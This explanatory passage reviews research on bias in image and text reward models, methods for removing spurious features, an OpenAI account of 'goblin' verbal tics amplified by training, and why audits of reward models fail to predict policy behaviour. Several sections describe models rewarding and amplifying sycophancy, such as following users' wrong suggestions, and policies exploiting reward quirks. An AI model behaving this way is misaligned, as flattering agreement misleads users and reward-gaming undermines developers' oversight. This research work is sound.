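Some reward models score images instead of text. Developers use them to choose among generated images, filter training data and improve image generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the scores these models give and what happens when a program optimizes for higher scores.

An image generator turns random noise into a picture. The researchers left the generator unchanged and adjusted the noise step by step to increase the reward. For each demographic group, they first found noise that produced a member of that group from a neutral prompt such as "A photo of a doctor". They then optimised the picture and had a classifier judge the person's apparent race and gender.

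Of the images that did not initially show a white person, 89% did after optimisation to raise the reward from a model called HPS, according to the classifier. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. Most images that initially showed a white person still did. Optimising to lower the reward largely preserved the other groups, which suggests that the reward caused the change, rather than optimisation itself.

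The classifier is a possible source of error because it was based on CLIP, and HPS is a retrained version of CLIP. Optimising for HPS might therefore cause the classifier to make errors without changing the person's appearance as much as the figures suggest. But this would not explain the ImageReward result as easily, and the published examples show visible changes.

Another experiment used prompts that specified the person's race and gender, such as one for a black woman holding a phone. Optimising for the reward model PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts had not asked for sexual content, so it is hard to justify rewarding it, let alone rewarding it more when the subject was a woman.

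The researchers also scored sets of existing images designed to differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. The images in each set shared a prompt, so their raw scores were comparable. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked white people highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore, another reward model, ranked white people above black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. For prompts about occupations, the models tended to give higher scores to the gender that makes up most of the occupation's workforce.

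The relevance judgement is that a person's race or gender doesn't make a picture a better match for "a doctor". Similarly, a picture of a woman carpenter is as accurate as one of a male carpenter, even though the male carpenter is more typical because most carpenters are men. Typicality might be a reason to prefer a certain mix of men and women across a thousand pictures.

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the images are not perfectly matched. Some also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, which could account for part of a gap in the scores. The optimisation experiments don't depend on the matching, and they show that the reward changes what a generator produces. A user who asked for a better picture of a black doctor and received a white one would have an obvious complaint, but the study measured only pictures and did not observe any users.

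### Whose opinions score highest

All the tests so far compare inputs that should deserve the same treatment. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked a different question, namely whose opinions reward models score highest. Seven reward models scored every answer option to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned each model's scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ ordered options, the alignment between a model and a group is

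$$1 - \frac{\text{WD}(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1},$$

where WD, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one would have to move the percentages along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

The overall match with people varied mainly by model, but the seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

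A good match doesn't necessarily mean that a model reflects a group's opinions. Suppose a reward model scores a question's four options equally, so each gets 25%. Its alignment is 0.97 with a divided group that splits 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, but only 0.53 with a group in which 90% choose the first option and 10% the second. A model with weak preferences will therefore seem closest to the groups that disagree most among themselves. This might partly explain why people with extreme views, who may agree more with each other, had low alignment scores.

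The study also can't show a failure of supervenience. Opposite answers about gun control differ in content, so a reward model can score them differently without being inconsistent. Elle states that the survey questions have no correct answers. The criticism rests on the assumption that a reward model should be impartial and not systematically favour the opinions of some groups over those of others. People can reject this assumption for particular questions, for example if they think one group's view of vaccines is better supported.

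Elle also added a description of a person to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female", to see whether the scores would move towards the opinions of that person's group. The scores hardly moved, and the models usually matched a group better without the description. This stability would be welcome for a factual question, but for a question about what the user thinks, it means that the reward model isn't using information it should use.

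Some of Elle's questions do have correct answers. One asks who probably planted a bomb, given that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Religion is no evidence here, whatever one's politics, so a reward model that prefers the answer that blames the Muslim is wrong. Two of the seven models, Beaver and an older one built on DeBERTa, tended to prefer the stereotyped answer to questions of this kind, and Beaver never preferred the answer that there was too little information. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may do better.

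## How are reward models and policies trained to ignore irrelevant features?

In the two repairs already described, Kumar and colleagues randomly added prefixes such as "I am a woman." to their training data, and the RewardExplainer developers added suspected features to rejected responses. Both repairs stop a feature from predicting which response is preferred, but someone must name the feature first. Other methods try to avoid naming it, or act later, on the reward model's internal representation, its finished scores, or the policy that learns from those scores.

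### Changing the data

Srivastava and colleagues call their method Crome. It adds the two kinds of pair described earlier to ordinary preference data: answers that a language model has improved or damaged in one attribute it listed as relevant, and ties between two answers under an unrelated question. If $\Delta$ is the reward margin, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{winner, loser}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

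The first sum is the usual loss, and $\lambda$ (set to 1) controls how much the ties count. The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is 0, and rises to 1.13 when the margin is 2 in either direction.

In the painkiller example, one reward model gave 2 points for a safety warning and another gave 0.05 points per word. Ordinary comparisons could not distinguish them because every answer with the warning was also 40 words longer. Suppose a language model replaces the warning with 40 words of small talk. The word-counting model gives both versions the same score, for a loss of 0.69, while the other model's loss is 0.13. Training therefore favours the model that rewards the warning.

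Real edits rarely change only one feature, because removing a warning usually shortens the answer too. Ties still penalize a model for rewarding length. If the original long and short answers appear under a question about tax and are labelled a tie, the word-counting model scores the long one 2 points higher and has a loss of 1.13. A model that rewards the warning wherever it occurs has the same loss, so training on the tie also teaches the model to reward a warning only when it bears on the question. The tie label assumes that two irrelevant answers are equally bad, which is usually fair, although irrelevant instructions for making a weapon are worse than an irrelevant recipe.

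Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also trains on neutral comparisons, reached 83.5%. Crome scored 10.9 points higher than RRM on safety prompts but 3.3 points lower on the hardest chat prompts.

Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt the reWordBench tests from their published description. A version of Crome that compares two responses directly did best on 21 of 23 transformations. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower on these tests than on ordinary RewardBench, in relative terms, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. So most of Crome's advantage on reworded inputs comes from ranking responses better in general, and only a little from being less sensitive to rewording.

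A model trained on the edited answers without ties did worse on both benchmarks than every version with ties. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties paired the winning answer with a version of the losing answer that a language model had rewritten to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style. These ties apply supervenience directly because they train the reward model to give the same score to two answers with the same relevant content. Some ties are more useful than others, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks them from a fixed pool by their estimated effect on the model's reliance on spurious features.

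Developers can also change how much weight each existing training pair gets. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice*, using RM-Bench, a benchmark with a short, a detailed and a formatted version of every answer. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in Hard pairs. Their standard reward model was right on 87.6% of Easy pairs but only 42.4% of Hard ones. They estimated how increasing each training pair's weight would change the loss on each set, chose weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and trained it again.

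Accuracy fell 14 points to 73.6% on Easy pairs and rose to 56.6% on Hard ones. When both answers had the same style, it went from 70.6% to 69.1%. A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three sets, so most of the accuracy lost on Easy pairs had come from rewarding style.

### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, changes the reward model's architecture. An encoder turns the network's internal state into two sets of numbers, $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$, and the scalar head computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. The intention is for $z^{nc}$ to hold everything irrelevant, such as length. The training objective has five terms:

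$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two parts to reproduce the original internal state together. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a second head trained to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$. The encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

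This objective separates features that predict the labels from those that don't, but a predictive feature can still be irrelevant. If labellers favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices. The adversary could use any length information in $z^{nc}$, so training pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, and the preference loss pushes it into $z^c$. The limit on information in $z^c$ may discourage some weak cues, but the objective doesn't guarantee that those cues are the irrelevant ones.

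The case for the method therefore depends on its test results. In the length test described earlier, rival models gave long solutions clearly lower scores and CausalRM did not, but this is weak evidence because the solutions were for different problems. The test for what Yang and colleagues call sycophantic bias is better. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues. If they added it independently, the chosen response was the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one response had it. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on pairs in which 30% of the chosen and 30% of the rejected responses had the phrase.

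The standard reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. A model that always followed the phrase when it appeared in only one response would have scored about 62%, so the standard model seems to have relied on it almost completely. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. However, the phrase doesn't express agreement with any opinion, so the test shows resistance to a stock opening but provides little evidence about sycophancy.

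Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when such a split is possible at all. They assume that hidden variables generate each text, and that no two settings of these variables produce the same text. Let $S$ be a known indicator of the spurious feature, such as the length of the response. The hidden variables that depend statistically on $S$ make up $Z_S$, and all those independent of it make up $Z_C$. The main assumption is that $S$ affects $Z_S$ strongly enough. For every set $A$ of hidden values (of nonzero size) whose membership depends on more than $Z_C$, there must be two values $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the indicator with

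$$\int_A p(z \mid S=s_1)\,dz \;\neq\; \int_A p(z \mid S=s_2)\,dz.$$

Their first theorem shows that a model that reproduces the data distribution then recovers $Z_C$ up to an invertible transformation, so it keeps all the information in $Z_C$ and nothing from $Z_S$.

The definition of $Z_S$ limits how useful the theorem is. In the painkiller example, long answers contained the warning more often than short ones. The warning's presence therefore depends statistically on length, so it belongs to $Z_S$, and a reward model trained on $Z_C$ would ignore it. The theorem is much more useful for ignoring a phrase inserted at random than for ignoring length.

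A second theorem requires several labellers instead of an indicator. Each labeller's reward must be a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus noise, and the labellers must vary enough in what they value. Training can then recover the variables that all of them use. If one labeller responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery, training recovers accuracy and clarity. The shared variables are the right ones only if every labeller uses every relevant variable and no spurious variable influences them all. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing could distinguish a spurious feature that everyone uses from a relevant one. The method would treat bold text as relevant if all the labellers liked it, and would drop an important variable if one labeller didn't care about it.

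Their experiments on text cover only the case where the indicator is known, and use small, old language models. In one, "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers more often in training than in testing. In the worst test condition, their method's accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. In another experiment, on shoe reviews, the figures were 60% and 31%. Random scores gave 49% in both, so the method avoided relying on the misleading feature but was still not very accurate.

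### Correcting the finished score

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model without training it again. To remove length bias, they feed the model long and short correct answers to the same maths questions and record its internal state $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token. The difference between the average state for long answers and the average for short ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then remove the part of each new state that lies along it:

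$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing is left along that direction. If the scalar head is linear, so that $r = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + c$, the new score is

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}).$$

The projection therefore raises or lowers each answer's score in proportion to $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$, the strength of the feature along $\mathbf{p}$. Suppose $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, and $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$ is −0.4. The feature was lowering the long answer's score by 1.2 points and the short answer's by 0.4, so the projection raises the scores by those amounts.

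This corrects biases in either direction. AllenAI-Llama-8B had penalised long answers, and the rate at which it ranked a long right answer above a wrong one rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa had favoured long answers, and its rate fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its earlier success had depended on length. DeBERTa's accuracy on short answers was close to chance before and after.

The repair for hedging also worked well. Putting a hedge in front of the right answer had lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points, but after the repair it lowered it by at most 2. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the plain version of the right answer almost every time. It now did so on 65% of the questions it ranked correctly and 34% of those it didn't, which is closer to how a well-calibrated model should behave. Results for option order were mixed. DeBERTa's large bias mostly disappeared, but Skywork-Llama-8B's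 accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions varied as much as before.

The projection can remove a bias only if the model encodes the feature along one or a few directions that carry little other information. Fein and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to tell long answers from short ones using AllenAI-Llama-8B's internal states. The classifier scored 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed one direction, a new classifier scored only 0.509. In the smallest Skywork model, a new classifier still scored 0.770, so length remained detectable along other directions.

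Sycophancy is hard to remove this way because agreeing with the user is sometimes right. Classifiers could not reliably separate helpful agreement from harmful agreement in any of the five models. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement from AllenAI-Llama-8B, it followed wrong suggestions on maths questions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%. When it had been wrong on its own and the user suggested the right answer, it followed the suggestion 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%. Other models followed wrong suggestions less often after this change, but most also followed fewer right ones.

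A direction found on one kind of prompt may also be wrong for another. The length direction came from maths answers, where AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised length. On RewardBench 2, the model tended to give longer responses higher scores even before the repair, which raised the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44. These correlations are hard to interpret because they pool different prompts. For a test on general instructions, Fein and colleagues found new directions from similar prompts, and the average size of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

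*SteerRM* (2026) also avoids retraining. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state into many separate features, so developers have more to choose from than a single direction.

### Training the policy

Demir and colleagues changed how the policy learns from the reward model, but not the reward model itself. Starting from four public sources of requests, they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write 1,636 pairs of prompts that differ only in race and 946 that differ only in gender. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted these 2,582 pairs into the three classes described earlier: pairs that should get the same answer, pairs that should get different answers, and pairs for which either is acceptable. Different answers are right when, for example, race or gender changes a health risk or determines which people belong on a list.

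The policy, a small Qwen model, was first trained on 10,000 prompts that mention no person, which left it even-handed but not very helpful. It was then trained for 1,000 steps with ordinary GRPO, using only pairs that call for the same answer. Its reward on unrelated prompts rose. But on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups grew larger than under any of the repairs, and accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment ended lowest.

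Three language models also rated its open-ended responses on whether the advice would stay the same for the other group and whether the response assumed the same ability, kept a neutral tone, or made unprompted comments about race or gender. All four ratings fell. These ratings are weaker evidence than the rest because the raters judged each response without seeing the one for the other group, and they agreed with each other only a little more than chance would predict. The model was also unusually neutral to begin with, and one that starts with more bias might change differently.

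The study compares four training objectives meant to prevent this. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two versions of a prompt, $y$ and $y'$ responses to them, and $\tau$ the word-swapping program described earlier.

Response Matching compares the policy's word choices. Let $q_t$ and $q'_t$ be its probabilities for the next token under the two prompts, given the same text so far. The objective adds their average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical, to the ordinary loss:

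$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{JS}}(q_t, q'_t)\Big].$$

This penalises even harmless differences, such as "he" for "she". It also misses serious ones, because small differences at each token can add up over a long answer. The resulting policy did well on multiple-choice tests but much less well in open-ended writing. Its answer about the role of a "female change management executive" included gender expertise as part of the job and a claim that women have stronger empathy. Its answer about a male executive included neither.

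Reward Symmetrization gives each response the average of its scores under the two prompts:

$$r_i^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y_i) + r(x',\tau(y_i))\big].$$

Averaging lowers the reward for a response that scores well only for its own group, but it doesn't penalise the gap itself. Scores of 10 and 2 average 6, which beats two scores of 5. The policy used fewer stereotypes but added paragraphs of unrequested comments about gender or race, possibly because such comments score well under both prompts.

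Reward Expectation Matching compares the average rewards of the two groups' responses, $\mu$ and $\mu'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-\mu')^2.$$

GRPO needs a reward for each response, so the researchers derive one from the gradient of this loss:

$$A_i^{\text{new}} = A_i - \alpha\,(m_i - m')(r_i - m_i).$$

Here $A_i$ is GRPO's usual training signal, $r_i$ is the response's own score, $m_i$ is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, $m'$ is the average under the other prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If one prompt's responses score higher on average, the best of them lose some credit. This correction can go wrong because the loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. If the reward model adds 3.0 points to every response under the female prompt, equally good answers differ by 3.0 points, and the objective pushes the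 policy to close that gap by giving women worse answers.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes the constants by comparing both sets of responses under the same prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\tau}_{\text{exp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

If $x$ is the female prompt, the first term takes the answers written for men, changes "he" to "she", and compares their average reward on the female prompt with that of the answers written for women. The objective compares only averages, so it can't detect different advice that earns the same average reward, or a patronising tone that doesn't change the reward model's score.

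This last objective received the highest ratings, and most of its remaining failures were unprompted comments or disclaimers. Policies trained with any of the four objectives earned about the same reward on unrelated prompts as those trained with ordinary GRPO, so the objectives reduced general helpfulness little, as the reward model measures it. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none kept the policy as even-handed as it had been at the start. Doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions but lowered the reward and the ratings.

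Demir and colleagues trained policies on a mixture of prompts to test whether they would still adapt when race or gender matters. They applied Reward Symmetrization or the transformed objective to pairs of prompts that call for the same answer, and the ordinary reward to the rest. On open-ended requests that call for different answers, raters found that both repaired policies used the demographic information as well as the ordinary policy did, and with better judgement and tone. But the policy trained with the transformed objective was less accurate than the ordinary policy on multiple-choice questions where the right answer singles out a group. The gap in yes-or-no decisions ended up the same with or without the repairs. The policies seem to have learned part of the distinction between the two kinds of request, mainly for the kind of writing they were trained on.

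### What the repairs need and what they cost

The table lists what someone must supply for each repair and how general accuracy changed. The figures come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the repairs.

| Repair | What someone must supply | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | A language model that can list and edit relevant attributes | +6.3 points on RewardBench |
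| Reweighting pairs | Test pairs in which style and correctness conflict | −1.4 points on RewardBench 2 |
| CausalRM | Only the preference labels | +1.7 points on dialogue |
| Ng and colleagues' method | An indicator of the spurious feature, or labellers with different biases | Not measured on a general benchmark |
| Projection for length | Contrasting examples of long and short answers | −0.8 points on RewardBench 2 |
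| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Prompt pairs labelled for relevance, and rules for swapping words | Reward on unrelated prompts close to ordinary GRPO |

If Crome's language model misses a relevant attribute, the reward model gets no extra training on it but can still learn it from the original preference data. If a developer who uses projection misses a spurious feature, the bias stays. Wrongly calling a feature spurious is worse, because the repair then removes something useful. CausalRM doesn't require anyone to decide which features are spurious, but it relies instead on the labels from which standard reward models learned their biases.

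Average accuracy can also obscure losses on some comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier methods for correcting length bias often improved accuracy when the preferred response was shorter but reduced it when the preferred response was longer. The paper's method, which adjusts the model during scoring, largely avoided this trade-off.

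Some of that lost accuracy was undeserved, as on the Easy pairs of RM-Bench, but some was legitimate. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and others that tested two common fixes, balancing the lengths in the training data and giving length a separate scalar head. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also more than doubled the share of misranked pairs on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

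## What does a passed audit show about the model trained on the reward?

An audit measures how much a feature changes the scores of a fixed set of texts. Developers usually want to know how often the policy will show that feature after training on the reward. A pass is weak evidence about the trained policy, because training can magnify a dependence too small for the audit to catch. Training also changes what the policy writes, so the reward model scores responses unlike those in the audit.

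### How a small premium grows

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a behaviour more common. Suppose a share $p$ of the reference model's responses to a prompt have some feature. In the ideal solution for policy training, each response's probability grows in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses with the feature, and $M_0$ the average over those without it. In this notation, the new share $p'$ satisfies

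$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}.$$

The feature becomes more common whenever $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. Suppose 1% of responses contain a certain word, and these score 0.2 points higher than the rest. The word ends up in 7% of responses with $\beta = 0.1$ and in 36% with $\beta = 0.05$. Demir and colleagues saw this kind of growth when ordinary GRPO widened the differences between a policy's answers to different groups.

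The factor $p(1-p)$ means that training has little effect on a feature that the reference model almost never produces. Skywork-Llama-8B often gives higher scores to answers with triple spaces, but training cannot amplify this feature in a policy that never produces it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who found this bias, caution that a policy need not learn every bias in its reward model.

The formula compares averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ rather than average scores, so an audit that reports only the mean score change can miss a feature that training makes more common. Suppose responses without a feature all score 0, while half of those with it score 0.3 and the other half −0.3. The mean score change is 0, but with $\beta = 0.1$, $M_1$ is about 10 and $M_0$ is 1, so training multiplies the odds of the feature by about ten. The policy learns to use the feature where it raises the score. Under weak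 optimisation, the change in odds depends only on the difference between the mean scores.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a premium of this sort that reached the public. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

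This did not look alarming at the time. The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

The instructions could explain part of this, since a model told to be playful will use odd metaphors. But the words had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. One would expect about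 half if the words had no connection with the reward.

That reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to samples without them. As the words became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the other samples. Reusing the model's outputs can make this worse. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the policy mentions goblins more often. When developers then train a model to imitate some of these answers, the habit grows stronger. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics.

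OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

Auditors who looked only at Nerdy prompts might have excused the preference, because mentioning a goblin is a fair way to be playful when the user has asked for playfulness. The preference is much harder to excuse in answers to users who hadn't chosen that setting. But the Nerdy reward never scored those answers, so no audit of its scores on the prompts where it applied would have revealed the problem.

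### Does the reward favour the word or its company?

Comparing outputs for the same task removes the constant that each prompt adds to its scores, but it does not isolate the effect of the word "goblin". An answer that calls a software bug a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. To separate the word from the tone, the tester could change "the goblin in your code" to "the bug in your code", leave everything else alone, and compare the scores. A control edit could use a playful image with no creature, such as "the banana skin in your code". If the banana skin scores as high as the goblin, the reward favours playful metaphors in general.

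Comparing natural outputs is therefore a weaker test of what causes the higher score. But it has an advantage in predicting behaviour, because training makes a word more common if the answers that contain it score higher for *any* reason. Suppose the reference model is playful in 10% of its answers, and goblins appear in 5% of the playful answers and in none of the others. The reward adds 0.36 points for playfulness and nothing for goblins. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share of playful answers to about 80% and the share with goblins from 0.5% to 4%. A counterfactual audit would correctly find that the word has no effect on the score, even though training makes goblins eight times as common.

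### Removing one feature from a reward

The same entanglement causes trouble when developers remove a feature from a reward. Lamparth and colleagues analyse this step in general terms. Take a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length or expressed confidence, and find the coefficients $g_1, \dots, g_K$ with which they best approximate the learned reward $r$ over the audit data:

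$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\,\phi_k + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\phi_k\, e] = 0 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The condition on the right means that the remainder $e$ has no linear relation left to any listed feature. To remove feature $i$, the developers subtract its part:

$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i.$$

If the reward rises by 0.01 points per word, for example, the repair deducts 0.01 points for each word.

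Suppose the developers check the repair by fitting the same features to $r'$ on the same data. Subtracting $g_i\phi_i$ leaves the other terms and the remainder unchanged, so the new coefficient of $\phi_i$ is exactly 0 and the other coefficients stay the same. The repaired reward therefore passes regardless of which feature was removed or whether removing it was a good idea.

A counterfactual audit with fresh edits is harder to pass. The coefficient $g_i$ measures an association, so it may differ from the effect of changing length alone. But a pass there would still describe the reward, and Lamparth and colleagues judge a repair by the policies. They compare a policy $\pi$ trained on $r$ with a policy $\pi'$ trained from the same reference model on $r'$. If $R$ is the true reward and $\phi_j$ is a spurious feature other than the one removed, the relevant changes are

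$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j].$$

| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

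Overcorrection can happen because the repair was too strong or because the feature was partly informative. Length, for example, is partly informative when long answers more often contain a necessary warning. Developers can distinguish the two causes by applying the repair at partial strength. If a weaker version improves the policy, the repair was too strong, and if none does, the repair removed something useful.

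### What audit data cannot distinguish

The main theorem of Lamparth and colleagues holds fixed the learned reward, the repair, the true reward, the list of features, the audit data and $\beta$, and varies only the reference model. It shows that every score computed on the audit data can be the same for four reference models, even though one leads to a successful repair, one to a contaminated success, one to a harmful substitution and one to overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every text in the audit.

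The proof needs only three features, which can be read as length ($\phi_1$), confidence ($\phi_2$) and accuracy ($\phi_3$). The true reward is accuracy alone, so $R = \phi_3$. The learned reward is $r = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3$, and removing length leaves $r' = \phi_2 + \phi_3$. Each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The features are independent in the audit data but may be correlated in the reference model's responses.

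Write $\Sigma$ for the matrix of those correlations. In the ideal solution, training on a reward with coefficients $c$ moves the average features to $\Sigma c/\beta$. The repair changes the coefficient of length from 1 to 0, which gives

$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}.$$

Rewarding length had also indirectly favoured whatever accompanies length in the reference model's responses, and the repair removes that effect. Accuracy therefore falls if longer responses are more accurate, and confidence rises if they sound less confident. The table shows four cases with $\beta = 1$.

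| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

None of these correlations exists in the audit data, so no score computed from that data can depend on them. A counterfactual audit has the same limitation, because the reward model is identical in all four cases and gives any fixed set of edited texts the same scores in each.

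The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, while the table uses −0.5, so confidence falls in the proof but rises in the table. Either change counts as substitution under the definition. That seems too broad, because showing less of another irrelevant feature is hardly a new way to exploit the reward.

The theorem shows that these four reference models exist, but it doesn't show that developers often encounter them. It also relies on audit data that differ from the reference model's responses. If testers draw the audit texts from the reference model and know $\beta$, they can weight each text by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. This works poorly when training favours responses that the reference model rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

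Audit scores still have some value despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and others that trained policies on ten reward models. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-$n$ sampling worked and 0.61 with how well PPO worked, so accuracy is a useful but rough guide to the resulting policy.

Scores that use only rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves each ranking intact, but in the ideal solution it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, halving a reward margin of 0.2 cuts its effect on the odds from a factor of 7.4 to 2.7. A repair can rescale the rewards like this without changing the reward model's accuracy.

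### What evidence would be enough

A second theorem shows that the tester can distinguish the four outcomes if they also have responses from both trained policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$, which the tester can calculate from those responses. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies what developers should measure.

Lamparth and colleagues accept best-of-$n$ sampling or a short training run in place of a full one. They recommend using at least two reference models from different families and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Developers should also publish the spread of the scores before and after the repair, so that readers can see any change of scale.

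The theorem assumes that the tester knows the true reward, a requirement that testers still cannot meet. Answer keys can substitute for the true reward on factual questions, but for letters or advice the tester needs human raters or a judge, who may share the reward model's bias.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues designed the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier to show substitution in ordinary training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps of GRPO on rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each response's reward and ran each setting four times.

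| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
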